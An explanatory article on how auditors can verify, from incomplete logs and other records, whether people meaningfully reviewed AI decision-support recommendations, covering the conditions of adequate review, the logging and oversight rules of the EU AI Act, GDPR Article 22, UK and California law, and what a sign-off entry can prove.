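# Verifying human oversight of AI decision-support systems from incomplete logs

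## What does it mean to verify that a human reviewed an AI recommendation?

Verifying human oversight means finding out, usually after an organisation has acted on an AI system's recommendation, whether a person examined the recommendation first, and how well. The question arises with decision-support systems, which produce a recommendation, score or draft and leave a person to decide. For example, a caseworker might confirm the refusal of a benefit, or a hiring manager might turn down an applicant with a low score. Human oversight is the broader term, and covers the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system's outputs and can reject, change or stop them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that an organisation has to designate particular people to do this and train them for it.

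The auditor, who may be an internal inspector or a regulator's investigator, almost never saw the reviewer decide. The auditor therefore has to rely on the audit log, a time-ordered and usually automatic record of who did what in a computer system, and on any letters, notes and memories that survive. The audit can come years after the decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts by fully automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed. A company that did have people reviewing such decisions would need to prove it from records several years old.

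### One case, from output to decision

Suppose a benefits agency issues 10,000 AI-recommended decisions in a year, and its rules require a caseworker to approve or reject each recommendation before the decision goes out. At the end of the year, an auditor finds that only 8,200 of the decisions have a sign-off entry in the log. A sign-off entry records that a named person approved or rejected one AI output. The auditor must still reach a conclusion about all 10,000 decisions, which auditors call the population.

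For example, a tenant applies for housing support, and the system compares the application with income data and recommends refusal because the tenant earns too much. At this point the software can easily record the time, the data it used, its output and its version number.

Next, the recommendation appears on a caseworker's screen, perhaps with a confidence score and a link to the tenant's documents. Records tend to be less complete for this step, because a system may store the recommendation without storing what it displayed. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. Phiri suggests that many organisations could show six months later that the override happened, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw or whether intervention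 was possible at that moment. Royce Priem replied in the same thread that these last two facts have to be captured at the moment of decision, because later paperwork cannot restore them. These are practitioners' impressions, not survey findings, but the point about timing holds however many organisations lack such records.

The caseworker then opens the file, compares the payslips with the income figure the system used, and possibly telephones the tenant. Opening a document may leave an access entry, and a call may leave a line in a telephone record. Reading and weighing the evidence leave no record unless the caseworker writes a note. Next, the caseworker signs off with a click, which records a name, a time and a choice. Finally, the agency sends a letter and its payment system acts on the refusal. Both steps leave dated records, often in systems not connected to the AI software.

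Several sources describe what a fuller record would contain. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, treats the human decision as evidence in its own right and lists the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, its time and any modifications. It also distinguishes an audit record, which is subject to rules on retention, access and integrity, from a log, which is whatever the software emits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), guidance for Australian government agencies, recommends links to the official's delegated powers at every stage and a system that can store the decision-maker's reasoning on matters of judgement. Both documents advise designers, but an auditor who arrives afterwards has to work with whatever the agency built.

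### The conditions of adequate review

Review is adequate when a competent person assesses the case before the decision takes effect and has the authority, information and time to change that decision. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met.

Competence requires the caseworker to know both the rules on housing support and where the system tends to go wrong. Gaube and colleagues divide the mental work into detecting a relevant cue and interpreting it, a useful division because people can fail at either. A caseworker may never notice that the income figure looks odd, or may notice and wrongly conclude that the tenant has taken a second job.

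Reviewers must have the authority to override an AI recommendation in practice as well as on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal power to override its classification. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. An auditor who read only the procedures would have wrongly concluded that the advisers controlled the decisions.

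The reviewer also needs enough information to detect an error. Suppose the system has counted a one-off payment as monthly income. A caseworker could discover this from the payslips, but not from a screen that shows only the word "refuse" and a score, however conscientious they are.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS contrasts checking that an image shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether the same image shows a traffic offence. No single number of seconds therefore separates a real review from a hurried one.

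When a review happens matters separately from how long it takes. A careful half-hour with the file counts for little if the tenant has already received the refusal. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes this view in its draft guidance on what the law calls meaningful human involvement, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026). The ICO says the person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision and while it can still change. An agency may have good reason to carry out a later review, which may repair the damage, but by then the system has in effect already made the decision.

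The last condition is that the reviewer actually assesses the case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. In the EDPS's reading, these employees had the power and understanding to stop a bad notice but were instructed to focus on other things.

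Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power over it, epistemic access (roughly, the relevant knowledge), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power and epistemic access correspond closely to authority, information and competence. Self-control and fitting intentions are hardest for an auditor to verify because they are states of the reviewer's mind. Training files and written delegations may establish competence and formal authority for a whole office at once, but whether a caseworker paid attention to this tenant's payslips has to be established for that caseworker and that file.

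### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

Whether the refusal was correct does not establish whether the caseworker properly reviewed the AI recommendation.

An adequate review can end in a wrong decision. The employer may have sent the agency a false income figure that nothing in the file contradicted. Or the rule may call for judgement, and a competent caseworker may reach a conclusion that a tribunal later rejects. In both cases the caseworker had the opportunity to change the outcome and used it properly.

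Careless approval will often produce a right decision, because the system is often right. A caseworker who approves a whole morning's recommendations without opening a file will have a clean record for that morning if none of them happened to be wrong. Financial auditors face the same problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its staff guidance, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), says that an auditor cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts, and must test the control directly. Errors that a control did let through are evidence about it, however, and the guidance tells auditors to take them into account.

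Some definitions of oversight refer to results. Gaube and colleagues measure its effectiveness by the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, and the EDPS likewise calls oversight effective when it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes. These definitions can conflict with those based on the conditions of review, because reviewers could meet every condition and still miss most of the system's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even trained people with plenty of time. But a reduction in likelihood can be observed only across many cases, so it makes sense to judge a single review by its conditions, and a body of reviews by both its conditions and its catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers reject or correct. A poor catch rate is a reason to doubt whether the conditions were really present or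 demanded enough.

### Three claims an auditor may have to support

"A human reviewed it" can mean at least three things, and organisations slide easily from one to the next.

The weakest claim is that a record exists. To support it for the tenant's case, the auditor finds the sign-off entry, checks that it belongs to this application, and looks for signs that somebody created or changed it afterwards.

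A stronger claim is that a person reviewed the case, which the log entry alone cannot establish. A colleague may have used the caseworker's account, or the caseworker may have clicked without looking. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's findings on recruitment software, includes a case study of the second problem. A tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager trained to review every score concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although a person issued them. Besides the click, an auditor would want evidence that someone engaged with the individual file, such as documents opened, a query to the applicant, or a note that mentions a fact from the case.

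The strongest claim is that the review was adequate, meaning that it gave an error a fair chance of being found. To support this claim, the auditor needs evidence on every condition, and much of it is outside the log, in training files, workload figures and the design of the screen. According to PCAOB staff guidance, checking a sign-off provides "little or no evidence" by itself that a review worked. In the guidance's example, a company's branch managers compare expenses with forecasts each month and investigate large differences. The auditor examines who makes the comparison and how large a difference must be to prompt an investigation, then obtains the information the managers used and independently repeats selected comparisons.

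Protecting the log better does not close the gap between these claims. Janssen (2026) argues this in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, using the question of whether a human was able to intervene. The answer depends on whether somebody had authority, and a usable opportunity to exercise it, when the decision was made. A log of only actions and times contains neither fact, so nobody can derive the answer from it, even if the log is provably free of tampering. Janssen concludes that a record must classify events in the legally relevant terms and preserve the relation between them. In the tenant's case, it would have to identify the user as an authorised decision-maker and link the click to a delegation that was in force, and a refusal that had not yet been sent, at that time. Janssen presents this only as a necessary condition, since a record with all the right fields can still be false.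 The argument also covers only yes-or-no findings about particular events. Richer log entries would not on their own establish whether the agency's caseworkers catch errors at a satisfactory rate.

If a review was adequate, then a review took place, but a review need not leave a record. A caseworker may have studied the tenant's file carefully on a day when the logging service was down. If the entry is missing, the claim that a record exists is false, but the claims that a review took place and that it was adequate are only unproven.

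### How a log can be incomplete

A log is complete if every event that should be in it is in it. It has integrity if nobody has altered or removed entries since the software recorded them. A log can have either property without the other: untouched entries may cover only half the events, and a full set may include some that an administrator has rewritten. For the benefits agency, the gaps could take any of these forms:

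- The system never captured the event. It may log approvals and ignore rejections, or rely on caseworkers to make entries by hand.
- An entry exists but lacks fields, such as the reviewer's name or the output under review.
- The agency deleted the entry when its retention period expired.
- A failed transfer between systems destroyed the entry, or somebody altered it.
- The entry survives intact, but the auditor cannot link it to a case, because a supervisor approved a batch under one number or the case received a new reference.

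*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) arrives at a similar catalogue from the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It includes manual or sampled logging, and logs that omit the system's version, without which nobody can reproduce the recommendation the reviewer saw. The types come from engineering literature and from questionnaires in which organisations described their own practices. The catalogue therefore covers faults in the design of logging but not accidental loss or tampering, and it does not indicate how common each fault is.

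The cause of a gap in the log affects what an auditor can infer from it. If the agency deleted all entries older than a certain date, the auditor can't tell from the deletion alone how carefully anyone worked before then. If caseworkers had to make entries by hand, the ones who skipped the entry may also be the ones who skipped the review. Some decisions may also lack a sign-off because no caseworker looked at the recommendation, in which case the log is complete. Without other evidence, the auditor can't distinguish those decisions from ones where a caseworker did a careful review and the software failed to save it.

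## What do civil laws require of human review and its records?

Several civil laws regulate human review of AI recommendations, but few of them require an organisation to record each review. A benefits agency can be required to have competent people oversee its AI system without being specifically required to log what they decide. An auditor has to assess the two duties separately, because an agency with a missing sign-off may have broken a rule on records, a rule on review, both or neither.

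In the EU, two laws would apply to the tenant's refused housing support. The AI Act regulates AI systems much like other products that can cause harm, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the use of personal data. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025. California has rules for businesses and for health insurers, but neither would cover a public benefits agency.

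### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include public authorities' assessments of eligibility for essential benefits, so the system that assessed the tenant would almost certainly be high-risk. The Act does not cover systems with an exclusively military purpose.

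The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, which is mainly about design, requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

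Nothing in this list requires a person to approve every output. The benefits agency's own rules require a sign-off on all 10,000 decisions, but Article 14 might also allow staff to monitor the system and step in only when something looks wrong. The 1,800 missing sign-offs alone would therefore not establish a breach of Article 14.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people from a distance, for example by comparing a face in a CCTV image with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if it treats two checks as disproportionate.

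Article 26 requires the agency, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements nearly match the conditions of adequate review, but they omit time. A caseworker with ninety seconds for each file arguably lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no limit on workload. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes that organisations also adopt criteria for the moral character of the people who intervene, though it is hard to think of a record that would document character the way a training certificate can document knowledge.

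The Act also leaves open how a deployer should prove that it assigned the right people. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The IAPP would expect a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, a route for escalation, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The advice is sensible, but Article 26 contains no such list.

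### What the AI Act's logs must contain

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists no particular fields for most systems. A log of inputs, outputs, version numbers and times might serve all three purposes without any record of a caseworker.

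Article 12(3) lists minimum log contents, but only for remote biometric identification. The log must give the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require other high-risk systems to log the names of their human reviewers. Even for biometric systems, the list omits what the verifiers saw and why they agreed. Where national law has lifted the two-person rule for the police, it is unclear whose names the log should contain, because the duty to log verifiers refers back to that rule.

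Some researchers read Article 12 more broadly. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events alone do not meet the article's requirements when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. According to the paper, many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation or oversight, and a log of the system's inputs and outputs misses them. It proposes extra log fields for transfers of authority, the system's declared and observed roles, oversight checkpoints, attempts to repair misunderstandings, and ownership of the final decision.

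The wording gives the argument some support, because the three purposes are broad and a deployer can hardly monitor the risks of a joint process from records of only half of it. But the legislators expressly required verifiers' names for only one kind of system, and the omission for the rest looks deliberate. The paper's illustrations are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about an airline chatbot's wrong advice. They show why fuller logs would be useful, but not that European law requires them. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, an auditor should not treat a missing reviewer's name as a clear breach of Article 12.

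An AI system's log could comply fully with Article 12 and still contain no sign-offs. The article applies to the AI system, but a caseworker may click "approve" in a separate case-management program that the agency bought from another company.

### Six months of logs

Articles 19 and 26 set the retention period. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's online copy of the Act, providers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains almost the same duty for deployers. Both duties cover only automatically generated logs that the organisation controls. If the provider hosts the system, the agency may control very few of these logs, so an auditor would need to ask both organisations for them. Neither duty covers notes that a caseworker typed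 into the tenant's file, because those are not automatically generated.

Six months is short compared with the usual time between a decision and an audit. Suppose the benefits agency made its 10,000 decisions at an even pace through the year and kept its logs for six months. An auditor who arrived on 31 December would find entries for only about 5,000 decisions, even if the software had logged every one.

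Whether the agency would have complied is open to argument. Six months is a minimum, and the main test is whether the period suits the system's purpose. If tenants had a year to challenge a refusal, a regulator could reasonably expect the agency to keep the logs for at least that long. However, both articles allow other laws to set different rules, in particular data protection law, under which organisations may not keep personal data for longer than they need it. An agency that has chosen a period in advance and written down its reasons will be in a better position than one whose software deletes old entries by default.

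The Act requires providers to keep documents about the design of oversight for much longer. Under Article 18, a provider must keep its technical documentation, which must include an assessment of the human oversight measures, for ten years after putting the system on the market. An investigator in the eighth year could therefore read how the provider expected people to oversee the system but find no record of whether anyone did so.

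### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as benefits, hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

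For AI in regulated products, however, the duties may be reduced before they take effect. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equal or better protection, and in those areas it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the rules on logging, oversight and providers' retention of logs. Deployers' duties under Article 26 would remain.

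Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market or into service before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. According to the regulation's introductory text, a provider that has sold a single unit by then can keep selling the same type and model under the same exemption. A private employer could buy hiring software in 2029 and have no logging duty under the Act, if that model was on the market before the relevant date and its design has not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The benefits agency could come under that deadline if it already uses its system.

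When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it gave the late arrival of technical standards and guidance as a reason for delaying the dates. A harmonised standard is a specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and if a provider follows it, its system is presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible, started work on a standard covering logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1), and a related international project covers AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970). The amendment also added deployers' duties under Article 26 to the guidelines that the Commission must write. Auditors meanwhile lack an officially recognised list of fields against which to check a log of human review.

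### The GDPR and fabricated human involvement

Human review has a different function in the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone housing support has such effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If someone meaningfully reviews the recommendation before the decision is made, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply.

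This gives organisations a reason to claim that somebody reviewed each case. European regulators warned against false claims of this kind in their guidelines on Article 22, quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP): "the controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement." The controller is the organisation responsible for the data. In disputes between drivers and the companies Uber and Ola, a Dutch appeal court had to judge whether the companies' human involvement met this standard.

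*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), includes passages from the guidelines on what counts as real involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count. The Dutch authority's document adds that reviewers need room to consider facts the algorithm lacks. In its example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the human assessor notices that the worker had a dental appointment.

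When the contract or consent exception permits full automation, the person affected can ask for human intervention afterwards, give their point of view and contest the decision. The ICO has stressed that these safeguards cannot be token gestures either, and that the later review should consider any new information the person provides. An auditor may therefore find two reviews of the same case, one before the decision and one after a complaint, but only the earlier one can take the decision out of Article 22.

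The GDPR is much less specific about records. It has no equivalent of the AI Act's logging rule and does not mention sign-offs. Article 5(2) requires the controller to comply with the basic principles of data protection, such as lawfulness and fairness, and to be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 24 extends the duty to demonstrate compliance to the whole regulation. If the agency argues that Article 22 does not apply because caseworkers reviewed its decisions, it must be able to support that argument. It may use logs, case notes, training records or any other convincing evidence.

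The guidelines do recommend that the controller record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in its data protection impact assessment, a study of risks that organisations carry out before starting risky processing. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) likewise advised the Dutch government that compliance with Article 22 must be an integral part of these assessments. But because an impact assessment describes a process rather than individual decisions, it can establish that the agency planned for a caseworker to check every refusal, but not whether anyone checked this tenant's.

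The GDPR also sets no retention period for evidence of review. The duty to demonstrate compliance is a reason to keep records, but the agency may not keep personal data longer than necessary. It could reduce this conflict by keeping the reviewer's name, the time, the choice and a short reason for longer than the tenant's payslips. Those fields are also personal data, so it would still need to justify how long it keeps them.

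A recent Dutch case shows how the duty to prove a review can matter separately from the duty to carry one out. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, uses automated tools to select returns and people for closer checks. In August 2025, the data protection regulator asked it for a corrective plan under which a selection could have significant consequences for someone only after meaningful human intervention (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The Belastingdienst's published response listed three serious concerns from the regulator's findings. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate it. The regulator could act on this concern without first determining whether the reviews had been poor or merely undocumented.

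### A human at the end may not be enough: SCHUFA

The Court of Justice of the European Union tightened Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to meet their payment obligations. A lender turned down a woman after getting information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to explain how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

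The court disagreed. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the credit agency could have refused to explain the score because it made no decision, and the lender, which did make one, would usually not have known how the score was calculated.

The judgment makes reliance on the output a legal question. The German court that referred the case had said that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. A bank employee may well have signed each refusal, but an auditor could not tell from the signatures how much weight the score carried, and would have to compare scores with decisions across many applicants. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so the comparison may leave considerable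 doubt.

The ruling matters most when one organisation produces the score and another makes the decision. If the benefits agency runs its own system, an auditor can apply Article 22 directly to the refusal and ask whether the caseworker really influenced it. A contractor that sells risk scores to the agency may also be making automated decisions, even though it does not write to tenants.

### The UK's reformed rules

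In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour). Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

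The new law mostly changes what happens when human involvement is not meaningful. Article 22B mainly restricts significant automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. With other data, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. Those safeguards require it to give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

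According to the ICO, the reform clarifies a standard of meaningful involvement already in its earlier guidance. If a hiring manager only glances at the red-rated candidates before rejecting them, but the employer believes the manager reviewed everybody, the employer will probably not have set up the Article 22C safeguards for those candidates. The employer is then in breach because the safeguards are missing, even though the law would have allowed it to automate the rejections.

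This makes evidence about individual cases particularly valuable, but none of the four articles requires a log of human involvement. UK organisations still have the general duty to demonstrate compliance and the same freedom to choose how.

### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses must comply with the duties specific to this technology from 1 January 2027. A business that uses the technology for significant decisions, for example on lending, housing, jobs or healthcare, must notify people beforehand, let them opt out, and give them access to information about its use, according to *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance* (2025), a post on the blog of Sourcepoint, a privacy software company.

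As in Europe, these duties depend on whether a person was involved. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In many cases, a business can also avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

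The definition is clearer than the GDPR's, since it spells out competence, information, authority and actual analysis, but it again leaves out time. A business must keep records of consumers' requests for at least 24 months, and its risk assessments for five years or as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer. The rules do not explicitly require it to log each human review, even though a business that relies on such reviews has far fewer obligations to its customers.

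California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers and health plans that use AI to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. An insurer cannot avoid this requirement by offering notices or an opt-out.

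The record is better here too, largely because of older provisions in the same parts of California law. When an insurer denies care, it must explain the clinical reasons in writing, and its letter to the treating provider must include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. Doctors will often have copies of these letters in their own files, outside the insurer's control. An auditor could use them to identify the person who supposedly made a decision and compare the stated reasons with the patient's history. However, software can still produce the name and the reasons, with the clinician barely reading them. SB 1120 also requires insurers to open their AI tools to inspection by the state regulators, but it sets no retention period of its own for evidence of the clinician's review.

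### What regulators suggest measuring

Because the laws leave so much open, organisations look to regulators for practical advice. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on its document in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, describes the document as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance. The AP's announcement of the final version, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents it as practical help. The document does not settle what counts as a "decision" or a significant effect under Article 22, although respondents to the consultation had asked for this.

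In May 2026, the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, followed with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a list of measures that those institutions can use to assess themselves. The checklist includes a warning that it is not a formal compliance assessment tool, and it does not determine when the law requires human oversight. An institution could tick every box and still break the law, or leave a box empty without breaking it.

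Both regulators suggest tracking override rates, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* confirms that the final Dutch guidance includes this measure. In its consultation draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called it a starting point for further investigation. Both regulators also recommend testing reviewers with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs deliberately placed among real cases, and suggest having reviewers make some decisions without the algorithm.

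Their other suggestions differ. The Dutch draft suggests looking at the number of complaints, objections and requests for human intervention, how long assessors usually have for a case, and how many cases they handle each day. The EDPS focuses more on the review process. It recommends measuring reviewers' average reaction time, how often they agree with each other, and the rate at which they detect errors. It also recommends that institutions record and analyse every override, and audit a fixed share of their decision logs, for example 10%, covering different types of outcome.

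A sample drawn from the log leaves out every decision that was not logged. If the benefits agency checked 10% of its 8,200 sign-off entries, it would examine 820 decisions, but none of the 1,800 without an entry. Even if it followed the suggestion every year, it would learn nothing about those unlogged decisions, which most need explanation.

Recording overrides can also discourage people from making them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a handbook for the Polish employment advisers which stated that the system recorded any change they made. A trainer had also warned them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. Corrections were rare. If only disagreement is recorded, agreeing with the system is safer for an anxious employee. An organisation could reduce this effect by recording approvals in the same detail as overrides and asking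 for reasons in a sample of each.

According to the summary in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), some respondents to the Dutch consultation wanted organisations to register their processes so that an outside supervisor could trace how a decision came about. As a protection, they also suggested letting assessors record that they disagreed with the algorithm. If a caseworker noticed the tenant's one-off payment but had no power to stop the refusal, this would preserve evidence of their objection, whereas a log containing only "approved" would make them look careless.

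### The laws compared

| Law | Standard of review | Record required | Retention period | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Competent, trained people with authority and support oversee the system; no general duty to approve each output | Automatic log of relevant events; no duty to name reviewers | Appropriate to the purpose, at least six months | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products; later or never for some existing systems |
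| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two competent people separately confirm each match, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work | Log that also identifies the verifiers | As above | 2 December 2027, with the same relief for existing systems |
| GDPR | Meaningful review by someone with authority and competence; otherwise Article 22 applies | No set form, but the organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance | No fixed period; no longer than necessary | 25 May 2018 |
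| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful human involvement; otherwise safeguards and some restrictions apply | As under the GDPR | As under the GDPR | February 2026 |
| California rules on automated decisions | Reviewer understands and analyses the output and can change the decision; otherwise notice, opt-out and access duties apply | Consumer requests and risk assessments; no explicit log of reviews | Requests: 24 months. Risk assessments: five years or the duration of processing, if longer | 1 January 2027 for duties specific to automated decisions |
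| California SB 1120 | Licensed, competent clinician decides medical necessity | Written reasons for a denial and, in letters to the provider, the responsible professional's name (from older provisions) | None in SB 1120 itself | 1 January 2025 |

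## What does a sign-off entry prove?

Suppose the log entry for the tenant's refusal reads: user 0417, 12 March, 10:42, case 2291, approved. If nobody has tampered with the log, this is good evidence that someone or something using account 0417 approved case 2291 at about that time. To conclude that the review was adequate, an auditor would also have to establish that the account's owner entered the approval, saw this recommendation, opened the tenant's documents, assessed them and could have decided otherwise.

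Small doubts add up along this chain. If the auditor is 90% sure of each of the five links, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is only about 59% (0.9⁵).

### From the click to the review

An approval from account 0417 may have come from the caseworker it belongs to, a colleague using the caseworker's unlocked computer, or a script that approved the whole queue. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025), which covers the legal risks of such records in the United States, reports that hospital audit logs also record where people access the system from. Location can reveal that someone else used the account, because one person can't approve cases in two distant offices within a minute. To detect a script, the auditor needs a log field showing whether the approval came through the case screen, a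 bulk function or another program. Requiring the password again at sign-off would give stronger evidence of identity, although people also share passwords.

The caseworker may have read the full recommendation before approving it, approved it from a list of case numbers, or read one version at 10:30 and approved another that the system had recalculated at 10:40. The sign-off entry could be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs the entry to include the number of the output it refers to, and the log to record when and on which screen the software displayed that output.

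Even a record that a summary was displayed does not prove that anyone read it. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, in which an AI summary of earlier notes appeared whenever a clinician opened a patient's chart, so a log of displays would include clinicians who never looked at the summary. Reading can also go unrecorded. Emergency doctors follow results for many patients on an electronic board, and *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* notes that the activity log cannot be used to estimate how long they spend on it.

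Next, the auditor finds no sign that user 0417 opened the payslips. The caseworker may have skipped them, but may also have had paper copies or relied on a junior colleague who had read them. Both innocent explanations have parallels in hospitals. A supervising emergency doctor may only have to attest a junior's note, and so leave little recorded activity. *Electronic patient blood management monitoring using routine health record data* compared surgical checklists with electronic prescriptions for tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. The two disagreed largely because working practices differed, and some specialties still used handwritten anaesthetic charts. The benefits agency could usefully log the name of each document opened, the user who opened it, and a link from a supervisor's sign-off to the junior's work.

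A caseworker may also open the payslips, scroll to the end and sign off without comparing them with anything. The best available evidence of a real assessment is probably a short written reason that includes a fact missing from the recommendation, such as the date of the tenant's one-off payment. "Income too high" is much weaker evidence, because the caseworker could have copied it from the screen or a template could have inserted it.

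It also matters when someone wrote the reason. Mototsugu Shiraki, a contributor to the forum thread *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, warns that people can rewrite a rationale afterwards to match the outcome. An edit history would reveal this, but a late note is not necessarily dishonest. Tewfik and colleagues give the example of a doctor who writes up a critical incident hours later. The defence may argue that the doctor was busy with the patient, while the patient's lawyer may argue from the same delay that the doctor wanted time to craft the note.

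The agency could also have caseworkers enter a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. If the final decision differs, the auditor has evidence that the caseworker took account of the output, but not that the change was an improvement. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* describes the same problem among people who audit mental health services. Their pass rates shifted after they began to receive AI ratings, but the researchers could not tell whether these auditors had adopted the AI's bias or become more accurate.

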